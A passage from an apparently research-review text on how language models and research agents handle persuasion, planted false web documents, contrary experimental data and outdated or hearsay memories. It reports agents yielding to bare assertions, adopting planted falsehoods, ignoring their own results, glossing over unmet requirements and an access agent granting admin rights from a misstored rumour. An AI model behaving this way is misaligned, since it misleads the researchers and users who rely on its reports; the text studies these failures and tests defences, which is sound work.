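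The experiments offer more direct support for a third cause, that models treat an assertion as evidence in itself. A bare statement of the answer accounted for most of the persuasive effect in DuET-PD, and an adviser no more accurate than chance could get Gemma to change its answer. This may be partly reasonable, because someone who responds to a quiz answer with "the correct answer is actually B" usually has the answer sheet, and a model may have learned this from its training data. The same habit is harmful in research, where a confident speaker often has no verified answer to rely on.

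Weak knowledge makes these problems worse. An unsure agent should give more weight to what others tell it, so it is right to yield somewhat on obscure questions. It errs when it yields as much to a speaker without evidence as to one who has it.

### Training for resistance and receptiveness

The simplest remedy is to give the model an instruction. Tan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to accept correct information and avoid being swayed by what might be incorrect. This helped somewhat on safety questions and hardly at all on knowledge questions. Huang and colleagues had more success telling models to hold on to correct answers, which raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 60.1% to 95.0% on questions where models had earlier given in. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 400 such cases raised its score to 98.6%. The same method raised Mistral 7B's score from 35.7% to 79.3% but left Llama 3.3-70B's almost unchanged,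 at 13.7%.

All of that fine-tuning trained the models only to resist persuasion, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether the models would still accept a true correction. A model could therefore score 98.6% either by weighing arguments well or by ignoring them.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2025) introduced persuasion-balanced training, which teaches models both to resist and to accept persuasion. Tan and colleagues extended this approach with Holistic DPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one in each pair more likely. For each message in the training conversations, GPT-4o-mini wrote an ideal reply, which politely refuted a false claim or accepted a true one with thanks. In one pair, this reply was the better response and the model's original was the worse.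 In another, the better response was the right answer when the question came up again afterwards. For comparison, a second version of the training used only the refutations. Both versions also rewarded right answers given before any persuasion.

The table shows what each remedy did to Llama-3.1-8B, again in percent after three rounds.

| Version | Knowledge: resistance | Knowledge: receptiveness | Safety: resistance | Safety: receptiveness |
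|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 3.4 | 98.7 | 5.8 | 71.7 |
| With the instruction | 5.2 | 98.6 | 19.0 | 87.3 |
| Refutations only | 93.4 | 14.4 | 99.3 | 1.2 |
| Holistic DPO | 26.5 | 89.4 | 86.0 | 70.3 |

Training on refutations mostly replaced the model's tendency to accept bad corrections with a tendency to reject good ones. On safety questions, its scores for resistance and receptiveness then added up to 100.5, about what a model would get by ignoring every message. With Holistic DPO they added up to 156, compared with 77 for the original model, so the model learned to distinguish good corrections from bad ones.

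Tan and colleagues highlight the safety result, in which accuracy under false persuasion rose from 4.21% to 76.54%. The improvement on knowledge questions was much smaller, with accuracy rising from 1.25% to 9.93%. The total on these questions rose from 102 to 116, and the model still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers.

Safety questions are probably easier to train for because the right answer is the harmless one, and a model that learns to pick it can ignore the argument. The trained model's accuracy before any persuasion also rose from 72% to 89% on safety questions, but stayed at about 37% on knowledge questions. Choosing between two datasets or two statistical methods is more like answering a knowledge question, because nothing on the surface marks the right option. Training can't teach a model whom to trust when it lacks the answer and can't look it up.

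Holistic DPO lowered the model's receptiveness by nine points on knowledge questions and about one point on safety questions. The full training set contained 48,332 preference pairs, and training took up to 18 hours. With about a fifth of those pairs, the model had a resistance of 75.4% and a receptiveness of 86.4% on safety questions, a slightly better total than with the full set. The test questions came from the same two collections as the training questions, and the messages followed the same templates, so these results don't show how the model would handle other kinds of persuasion.

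### How far the results apply to newer models

All the models named in these experiments date from before the middle of 2025, even where the study appeared in 2026. Newer models did not consistently resist persuasion better than older ones. GPT-4o resisted repeated falsehoods far better than GPT-3.5, but the newer Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in DuET-PD yielded more than the older ones. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to how a model such as GPT-6 Astra would behave, and it would be wrong to assume that the problem has either gone away or become worse.

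Whatever the model, tests should measure both whether it agrees with users too readily and whether it can still change its answer. A test for agreeing too readily, such as Anthropic's, measures only the first. *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026), a framework for medical questions, covers more of the problem by testing whether a model keeps a correct answer, keeps a justified refusal to answer, and can still change its answer. Keeping a justified refusal matters for research too, because someone can persuade an agent to report a finding after it has rightly concluded that the evidence is insufficient.

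Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than any of these models, mostly erred by being too stubborn in the six-day research projects. However, its critics there were other AI systems, and a supervisor's opinion might have influenced it more.

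## Experiments on agents during a research task

In the conversation experiments, a model faced one question and one challenger, and it couldn't look anything up. An agent doing research reads dozens of pages, runs code and keeps notes. It usually meets a false claim in one source among many, with nobody pressing it to agree, and it can check the claim before using it. Researchers have tested whether agents do check, and whether they treat their own experimental results more carefully than other people's claims.

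### One false document

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web and write long reports with sources. For each of 100 report-writing tasks from DeepResearch Bench, they chose a specific conclusion and checked by hand that it was false. They then generated documents that supported it and added them to the agents' search results, without publishing anything on the web.

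In one task, the agent had to work out how to model an electric field around a catalyst when nobody knows which way the molecule is facing. The false conclusion was that a nonexistent feature in a recent version of a chemistry program solves this problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field already use it.

The main tests used two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. The false-conclusion adoption rate is the share of finished reports that endorse the false conclusion. Reports that only mention or dispute the conclusion don't count as adopting it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged the reports, and it agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

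Without the planted documents, the adoption rate was 0% in all six combinations of framework and model. One document raised it to 54.7% on average. The 0% rate is unsurprising, because an agent is unlikely to invent the same falsehood unprompted, but it shows that the planted documents caused the adoptions. More documents added little, with rates of 59.5% for two, 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five. The agents therefore didn't treat every extra document as strong new evidence, though perhaps only because the first had already been enough.

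Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial system. They couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as files and left its web search on. The system adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. These figures are hard to compare with the others because an agent may reasonably give more weight to a file from its user than to a page it found itself.

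Some of the differences between systems came from whether an agent found the false documents. With Intern-S1-Pro and three documents available, WebThinker retrieved at least one in 72% of tasks and DeerFlow in 94%. Once they had retrieved one, they adopted its conclusion at similar rates, 76% and 81%. WebThinker's lower overall adoption rate, 55% compared with DeerFlow's 76%, therefore came more from finding the documents less often than from better judgement. Using a stronger model didn't reliably reduce adoption. DeepSeek-V4 Pro ranks highest of the three models on a general index of capability, but it had the highest adoption rate in WebThinker.

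### When the document arrives and what it looks like

Timing had the largest effect of anything Zhu and colleagues varied. In this test, they used up to three false documents. Agents adopted the documents' conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they could appear from the middle of the research onwards, and 85.5% when they appeared in the last search before the agent wrote its report. In the last case, the rate was at least 77% for every combination of framework and model.

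Agents probably adopt fewer early falsehoods than late ones because the rest of the research may contradict or displace them. WebThinker's results fit this explanation. It adopted far fewer early falsehoods than DeerFlow (27.7% compared with 53.3%) but slightly more late ones (87.7% compared with 83.3%), so it had an advantage only when there was research left to do. However, the late documents were also the most recent text the agents had retrieved, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of recency from that of a lack of time to check.

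In these tasks the agent only had to write a report, so a claim from its first search did not commit it to any later choices. False claims found early may do more harm in projects where later work builds on the first choices.

The apparent source mattered less than the timing. When only the publisher changed, open-source agents adopted the document's conclusion in 61.0% of reports for a leading institution, 57.7% for a middling one and still 46.2% for an obscure one. Gemini Deep Research distinguished between publishers much more sharply, with rates of 54%, 46% and 8%. Some deference to publishers is sensible, because a good institution is more often right.

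The form of the document made a larger difference for the open-source agents. The rate was 61.0% for documents that looked like research papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. The papers were also longer and more detailed than the posts, so the agents may have responded to the detail rather than the prestige. The rate varied little with position in the search results, from 66.2% at the top of the list to 64.5% at the bottom.

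### Recognising a falsehood and repeating it

Before the experiment, five models with access to search judged each document separately, and all five classified every document as misleading. Three of them were the models that later did the research, and they put the falsehoods in their reports despite being able to recognise them.

The most obvious difference is that a verifier has to decide whether one document is true, while a research agent has to say how to model an electric field. A document that answers the agent's question looks like progress, and nothing in the assignment prompts the agent to check whether the software feature exists.

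Checking an invented fact also takes a deliberate search, because nobody publishes a page saying that a program lacks a feature no one has heard of. A verifier that looks for the feature and finds no trace of it can treat the absence as a warning, but an agent searching for methods in general never notices the absence.

A third possibility is that the claim gets separated from its source before it reaches the report. WebThinker condenses what it reads into notes and writes the report section by section. In the runs that Zhu and colleagues inspected, DeepSeek-V4 Pro retrieved false evidence early and reused it when writing later. Losing the source can't be the main cause, because DeerFlow passes documents to its report writer largely intact and still adopted more falsehoods than WebThinker.

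Knowledge cutoffs may contribute too, although the study didn't test this. A software feature that is missing from a model's training data may still exist, because the developers may have added it after the model was trained. To avoid writing outdated code, an agent should therefore trust current documentation over its memory, but this leaves it with little defence against false claims about new features. Comparing agents' responses to false claims about new developments and about old, well-known facts would show how much cutoffs contribute.

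Zhu and colleagues revised the documents until all five verifier models rejected them, so the experiment covers only falsehoods that these models can detect. Honest mistakes in reputable sources are often harder to spot.

### Two partial defences

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow, where the adoption rate without any defence was between 60% and 76%, depending on the model. One defence added an instruction to the user's question, telling the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or several independent sources supported it, and to qualify or leave out anything with weaker support. This lowered the rates to between 37% and 57%. The agents' failure to question what they retrieve therefore explains some, but not all, of the problem.

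The other defence was a second agent, running on the same model, that checked the important claims in the finished report and corrected or removed those it couldn't support. With this defence the rates fell to between 20% and 58%, and with both defences they ranged from 15% to 62%. The combination worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, but with Intern-S1-Pro it did worse than either defence alone.

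One reason may be that the checking agent searched the same collection, including the false documents, and could mistake a planted document for confirmation. Checkers outside the experiment face the same problem, since a false web page is still there when a second agent looks. A checker that avoids the original report's sources, or at least requires a source of a different kind, might do better.

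The adoption rate measures only how well agents resist false documents. Testing whether the defences improve judgement would also require planting true but surprising documents and counting how many the agents reject.

### Opinions that drift during reading

Documents without false claims can change how an agent answers later. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their opinions, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. The debates ran for up to ten rounds and were about moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests. In the reading and research tasks, models studied political figures and texts, then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control.

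They also measured behaviour by giving the model a task in which each option implied an opinion. After asking about a ban on single-use plastics, for instance, they let the model choose which cutlery to order. The table shows the percentage of answers or actions that changed.

| Model | Opinion after debate | Opinion after reading | Opinion after research | Action after research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
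| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 8.1 |

GPT-5's 54.7% matches the average in Zhu and colleagues' study by coincidence. It rose to 72.7% when the other model used factual information as a deliberate persuasion technique. The debate column isn't directly comparable with the others, because the questions differed and Geng and colleagues chose debate topics on which models often disagree.

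Every model changed its opinions less after research than after reading. In the reading condition, the model received up to 80,000 words from publications on one topic. In the research condition, it chose its own sources and summarised them, so it probably saw a more varied and much shorter selection. The smaller change is mildly reassuring for research agents, although an agent that reads forty papers by supporters of the same method is closer to the reading condition.

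The first author's summary on AIhub, *The malleable mind* (2026), reports that models became more conservative after reading conservative texts and more progressive after progressive ones, and that more capable models often shifted more. Geng and colleagues think the two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1, moved little in the reading and research tasks because they learn less from long contexts. If so, some of their apparent stability comes from making little use of what they read.

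Agents' stated opinions and actions sometimes changed by different amounts. After doing research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated opinions but 9.9% of its actions. In long persuasion sessions, stated opinions changed early and then levelled off, while actions kept changing. Asking an agent whether it has changed its mind is therefore a poor way to tell whether it has. The study shows that context changes models' opinions and actions, but it does not show that context makes them wrong, because none of these questions had a correct answer.

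### Persuasion about something else

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, tested whether persuading an agent on one matter affects its work on another. They tried to change the agent's view on a controversial claim, such as whether people should protect their own privacy online without extensive government rules, and then gave it either a hard coding problem or an unrelated topic to research on the web. The agents ran on three small models: GPT-4.1 nano, Mistral NeMo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B.

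Persuasion before the task had no consistent effect. Agents that had changed their view didn't differ significantly from the others in how long they coded, how they revised their programs or how widely they searched. After persuasion, agents with some assigned personalities seemed to search more, and agents with others less. Jeong and colleagues suggest that real effects cancelled out, but random variation would produce the same pattern.

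The comparison is also weak because these models changed their views easily. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B switched sides and stayed there in 87% of trials in which nobody tried to persuade it. The agents counted as persuaded probably included many whose views were unstable.

In a second experiment, the researchers skipped the persuasion and wrote the belief into the same message as the task. Agents with an assigned belief ran 26.9% fewer searches than agents with a neutral stance (3.2 versus 4.3) and visited 16.9% fewer distinct pages (4.4 versus 5.3). The researchers had told these agents to visit at least five websites, which many of them must not have done. Agents instructed to disbelieve the claim behaved almost exactly like the neutral ones.

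It is unclear why believing an irrelevant claim would shorten a search when disbelieving it doesn't. The study used only five research topics and three small models, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. For now, the study gives little reason to fear that an argument about privacy will harm later research on diabetes, though there is more reason for caution when an opinion is written into the task itself.

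### Results that agents ignored

Agents that accept a stranger's document may still disregard the results of their own experiments. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. In one domain, the agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a solution by adding reagents in a simulated laboratory and watching for colours and solids.

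The researchers then analysed a sample of runs step by step, labelling each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment. The sample covered 619 tasks, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* In 68% of the runs, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53% it left a claim untested, and in 71% it never updated a belief. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%, and used several independent tests on one hypothesis in 7%.

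The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent, such as when its first guess was right, so it doesn't measure how receptive the agents were. Likewise, the 68% includes any run in which the agent overlooked even one result.

Agents ignored evidence most often, at a rate of 82%, in tasks that follow a set procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. They still did well on many of these tasks, perhaps because much of the output only confirms that a step worked. The 60% rate in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses is more worrying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the runs and agreed closely with human experts on 25 of them. But the labels depend on what the agents wrote, and an agent can take a result into account without mentioning it.

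Fei and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which an agent running on DeepSeek-V4 Pro tested how well models detect slipping in artificial data it had generated, and reported that none exceeded 85%. It said the artificial data was plausibly harder than real data, but dismissed this possibility with arguments that didn't address it. The agent's earlier version of the data had produced a score of 100%.

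Newer agents still do this. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), researchers read 64 attempts by nine agents to solve open research problems. Recurring faults included accepting results as satisfactory despite contradictory evidence and documenting unmet requirements instead of meeting them.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better programs around the model can't repair the problem and that developers must train models to reason differently. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the surrounding program for 1.5%. However, they compared only two such programs, and neither was built to make an agent revise its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a program built for that purpose. Agents that only planned their work never wrote down a belief and updated it against the evidence, but agents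 with a protocol that tied every change of belief to a specific result did. The recorded updates may still be wrong, but a reviewer can check them.

### Shuffled results

An agent can discuss a result and still make the same choice it would have made without it. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested for this by giving agents false results. The agents had to find genes that affect a trait, such as how much of an immune protein a cell makes. In each of five rounds, they picked 128 genes to switch off and then received the measurements. In the control version, the researchers randomly reassigned the measurements among the genes, which made the feedback useless.

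The agents did about as well when their feedback was made useless by shuffling the results. In one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 relevant genes with real results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. In another, it found 78.8 with real results and 79.4 with shuffled ones. Across three models and five datasets, agents did better with shuffled results in nine of fifteen comparisons. Their success must therefore have come from what the models already knew about genes.

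The real results contained usable information. A standard statistical method, given the model's own numerical representations of the genes, found more than the agent in eight of the ten comparisons that used the two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B.

All three models are now old, and later studies reached different results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) ran a similar gene search with newer models. Every model did worse when it wasn't told which genes had turned out to matter, so the models had been using that feedback. A system trained specifically to learn from such feedback still outperformed them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models can apply Bayes' rule to a series of results in a simulated laboratory. Models broke the rule when they answered without reasoning first, but modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities and stayed consistent over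 more than ten data points.

### Data against what the model knows

Newer agents can learn from data, but they don't always base their answers on it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested agents on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, using three edited versions of the data files. One version kept the evidence for the correct answer, one removed it, and one reversed it so that the data supported a different option. The agents had no web access.

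Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the researchers removed the evidence, only 35% of runs reported that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and most of those gave the original answer anyway. In one run, the agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset, then chose PECAM1 as "the only option left".

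The format encouraged this by requiring the agents to choose an answer. When Zhang and Li offered "the provided data are insufficient" as an option, the credit agents earned for the original answer fell by more than half. The six-day projects similarly gave the agents no way to report failure.

Reversed data is a harder test because it does support an answer. The Claude agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with the original data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could already read the data, but recognising a familiar gene had often stopped them from acting on it.

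An agent can be right to keep the familiar answer when a dataset contradicts decades of research on a well-known gene, because someone may have mislabelled the samples and, by Bayes' rule, a strong enough prior belief should survive. But it should then report the conflict, and in most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned one. More capable models did not follow the data more often. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the three models, followed reversed data in 72% of runs, compared with 59% for Opus 5.5 and 52% for Sonnet 5.

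### A human idea as the starting point

A score can settle some of these questions without relying on the agent's judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) describes agents that train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of small language models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in groups of five for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program. The program never showed them the test questions, and it disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

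The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. They started 30 runs with one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs reached similar scores. Giving each of five parallel agents a different human idea didn't help either.

The seeded agents had to implement the human idea faithfully first, but could drop it if another approach was clearly better. Good ideas may have added little because the agents would soon have found something equally good without them. Bad ideas did little lasting harm, presumably because the agents could see from the score that they were bad. As Chen and colleagues point out, the comparison doesn't show that human ideas are useless in general, because both sets of agents had also read the same survey of existing research.

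By contrast, in the six-day projects of Kirgis and colleagues, agents using the same model committed to weak approaches within hours. Nobody could reliably score a half-finished paper on personas, so the agents had to judge for themselves whether an approach was working. The lack of a reliable score is the most obvious explanation, because an agent that can rank its attempts by a trustworthy number can abandon a bad one without interpreting evidence well. But the tasks differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause.

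The score is a limited safeguard. The reported winner is the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck inflates its result. When agents optimised for a single test instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Most research decisions, such as which question is worth asking, have no score.

### Do words outweigh data?

These results suggest the hypothesis that written claims sway agents more readily than data does. In Zhu and colleagues' study, one false document changed more than half of the reports. In the laboratory tasks, however, agents often ignored their own measurements, and shuffling the results of the gene experiments made no difference.

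The hypothesis fails in this simple form. With the gene names hidden, agents followed reversed data in 93% of runs, a higher rate than for any kind of false document in the open-source systems. In several cases, words also failed to change what agents did. Persuasion about privacy had no consistent effect on later searches, and agents in the six-day projects read repeated, justified criticism without changing their methods.

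Prior knowledge explains more of the pattern than the form of the evidence does. Models don't resist a document about an unfamiliar software feature, while data about a famous gene contradicts something they have learned many times. Comparing the two therefore confounds the form of the evidence with the strength of the belief it challenges. The age of the models is another confound, since the most striking evidence that models ignore data comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and smaller models.

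Effort may also matter. An agent can copy a document's stated conclusion or answer from a familiar gene name with little work, but raw measurements require analysis. Similarly, adding a caveat takes one sentence, while addressing a serious criticism may require new experiments. If agents tend to take the easiest acceptable route to a finished report, they will seem easily persuaded in some studies and hard to persuade in others. This would also explain why a plain score works well, since an agent can use it without interpreting the underlying data. The conjecture fits the results, but none of these experiments varied effort alone.

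A fair test would give the same agent the same finding in two forms, once as a table of measurements and once as a sentence from a colleague. The finding should be true in half the trials and concern something the model has no prior information about. In further trials, the table and the sentence should contradict each other. None of the studies did this. The closest case is Trehan and Chopra's evaluating agent, which trusted another agent's reports of success. It hadn't relied on the raw logs, so it may never have had to choose between the reports and the data.

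## Experiments on stored memories

Researchers have measured how agents behave when a stored note is out of date or no longer shows where its information came from. Most of the experiments simulate personal assistants that book rooms or plan journeys, so the results apply to research agents only by analogy.

### Changes that nobody announced

The cyclist with the broken leg comes from STALE, a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an older memory false without contradicting it. In some scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user mentions living in Seattle and later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one fact undermines a different one, as when the cyclist's injury affects the commute. Chao and colleagues placed each pair of remarks in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens, filled mostly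 with unrelated sessions.

They then tested each scenario with three questions. The first asked directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumed that the user does, by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third asked for a commuting plan for the week without mentioning the bicycle or the leg, so the model had to apply the change unprompted.

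The same thing could easily happen in a research project. Suppose, in an example that isn't from the benchmark, that an agent has noted that the lab trains its models overnight on the university cluster. A month later, the supervisor complains that builders have cut the power to the machine room until March, and asks for help with a letter about the noise. The direct question would be whether the lab still trains on the cluster. The question with a false assumption would be a request for tonight's job script, "since we run everything on the cluster". The practical test would be a request to schedule the next five runs. An agent could answer the direct question correctly and still schedule the runs on machines that have no power.

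The table shows the percentage of correct responses for four models, and for GPT-4o-mini with a memory system called LightMem.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with LightMem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same fact: notices the change | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 |
| Same fact: rejects the assumption | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Same fact: acts on the change | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 23.5 |
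| Related fact: notices the change | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 |
| Related fact: rejects the assumption | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Related fact: acts on the change | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of any existing system, and only CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, scored higher. The evaluation included no Claude models. Every model in the table was worse at detecting that a change in one fact had undermined another. This is also the harder case in research, where a change of hardware or funding can affect many earlier decisions.

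The questions with a false assumption produced the worst results, but some of these failures are debatable. A user who talks about riding every day has provided new information, and the injured leg may have healed. The best reply would mention the injury and ask whether it has healed, but most models went along with the assumption.

Adding a memory system seldom helped. Of the five existing systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini, only LightMem beat the model without a memory system. When a new remark arrived, LightMem's search for related entries found the outdated memory in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update. The rest stayed in the store alongside the new remarks. LightMem later retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the direct questions, but still answered 56.1% of those questions incorrectly.

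Chao and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its context, in two Qwen models. The models gave little attention to the earlier session while processing the later one, so there was little sign that they connected the two remarks before being asked a question. When they acted correctly on the change, they tended to give relatively more attention to the later session. Attention patterns don't establish causes, but these suggest that designers shouldn't rely on a model to detect a conflict just because both remarks are in its context.

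### A later date on an old note

The remarks in STALE give a model indirect evidence of a change. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied simpler conflicts, in which a stored note held one value and the current value was either absent or stated outright. They tested four Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on 300 scenarios, each with three possible answers. Their main measure, stale-value reliance, is the share of trials in which the model acts on the outdated value.

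In half of the scenarios, the model needed the note to do the task, such as booking the user's usual airline, and had no current source. Reliance on the note ranged from 0.92 for the smallest model to 1.00 for the two largest. A model with no other information has little reason to choose anything else, although Hu and Ramachandran call this reliance over-trust. The more useful finding is that outdated notes made the models less accurate than having no note. They were right about a third of the time when they guessed without a note, but almost always wrong with an outdated one. Letting the smallest and largest models reason first didn't help, which is unsurprising because reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

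In the other half, the prompt also contained the current value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar entry with the correct meeting room. The smallest model followed a plain outdated note in 19% of trials, and the others never did. The researchers then made the note look more plausible, partly by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. At the strongest setting, the larger models followed the note more often than the smaller ones, with rates of 63%, 72%, 93% and 100% from smallest to largest.

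To find out what made the note convincing, the researchers varied four of its features in every combination. The table shows how much each change affected reliance, in percentage points, averaged over the settings of the other three features.

| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Remove the label marking it as a note | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Date it later than the current information | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
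| Give it an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Place it before the current information | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

The date had the largest effect on the two larger models. Dating a note one day later than the current information was enough to produce this effect, and a separate test confirmed that the larger models read the dates correctly. They favored the newer date, a rule that usually works because newer information is more often right, but in this case the newer date was misleading. Llama models with three and eight billion parameters reacted to the date in the same way, but the reversed effect of position appeared only in Qwen.

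A research agent could accidentally give its memories misleading dates. If it consolidates last month's conversations today and stamps the result with today's date, an old remark will look newer than a web page published last week. A memory store should therefore record when someone made a claim separately from when the agent last rewrote it.

Hu and Ramachandran tried two ways of helping the models choose between conflicting items. One added each item's source and date, and the other removed the outdated item beforehand. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

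| What the model received | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both items, unmarked | 49 | 43 | 37 | 41 |
| Both items with source and date | 79 | 72 | 90 | 95 |
| Only the current item | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Sources and dates helped every model but were nearly enough only for the larger ones. Removing the outdated item worked for all four models, but the researchers already knew which item was outdated. A working system would have to identify it, which the STALE results suggest is the difficult part. Instructing the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made results worse.

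All these models are small, and the "calendar" was fixed text in the prompt. An agent with a live calendar could query it again when it conflicted with the note. The problem also extends beyond memory, since the three smaller models relied on the same wrong item more when the researchers presented it as a document than when they labelled it as a memory.

### Old and new facts together

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues found in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) that a model can retrieve the current fact and still not use it. They used a collection of numbered statements in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one about the same fact. An early statement might say that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one that Thomas Kyd did. The prompt explained the numbering and told the model to ignore what it knew about the real world, so the right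 answer was Kyd.

Each model answered 74 questions in two versions, both with four statements. The first version contained the current fact and three unrelated statements. The second replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated fact. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%, and the larger and newer Qwen3-14B's fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where an answer changed from right to wrong, the model chose the outdated fact. Because both versions had the same number of statements, a longer context can't explain the drop.

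However, the outdated facts often matched common knowledge, so a model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be following the old statement, its training, or both. Hu and Ramachandran's results suggest that training matters, because they tested arbitrary values, such as room numbers. When the old and current values were both in memory, Qwen3-8B never chose the old arbitrary value, while the larger Qwen3-14B chose the old value on 12% of the questions about familiar facts. The two tests differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, a research agent will have most trouble replacing a stored fact that its model also learned in training, such as which small model is best.

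When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy across all 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the retrieved text included the current fact every time. The outdated fact was already included at the lower limit, so the extra statements apparently made the conflict between the two facts harder to resolve.

Complete memory systems show a similar pattern. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, tested seven of them with questions about preferences that a user had changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash relied on an outdated preference in 16% of cases when it could see the whole conversation. Every memory system raised this rate, to between 22% and 49%. The weaker Qwen3-8B had a rate of 56% with the whole conversation, and three of the seven systems lowered it slightly.

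### Hearsay stored as fact

Products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to turn conversation into short statements that an agent can retrieve later. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examined what happens to doubtful claims during this conversion. In one test, the conversation contained a casual remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. mem0 stored it as "Alice's clearance is admin". Alice was only allowed to view files, but an agent that controlled access read the note and granted every request that an administrator could make.

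Kwon then skipped the memory product and put the false claim directly into the prompt in different wordings. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
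| Attributed to a "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The 81% reflects the mix of requests in the test, so it isn't an error rate for real systems. Kwon concludes that agents respond to the confidence of a claim and not to its source. The effect of confidence is well supported, but the claim about source needs a qualification. A flat statement already produced the highest rate in the table, which left no room for an official source to raise it. However, attributing the claim to an ordinary user rarely made the agents more careful.

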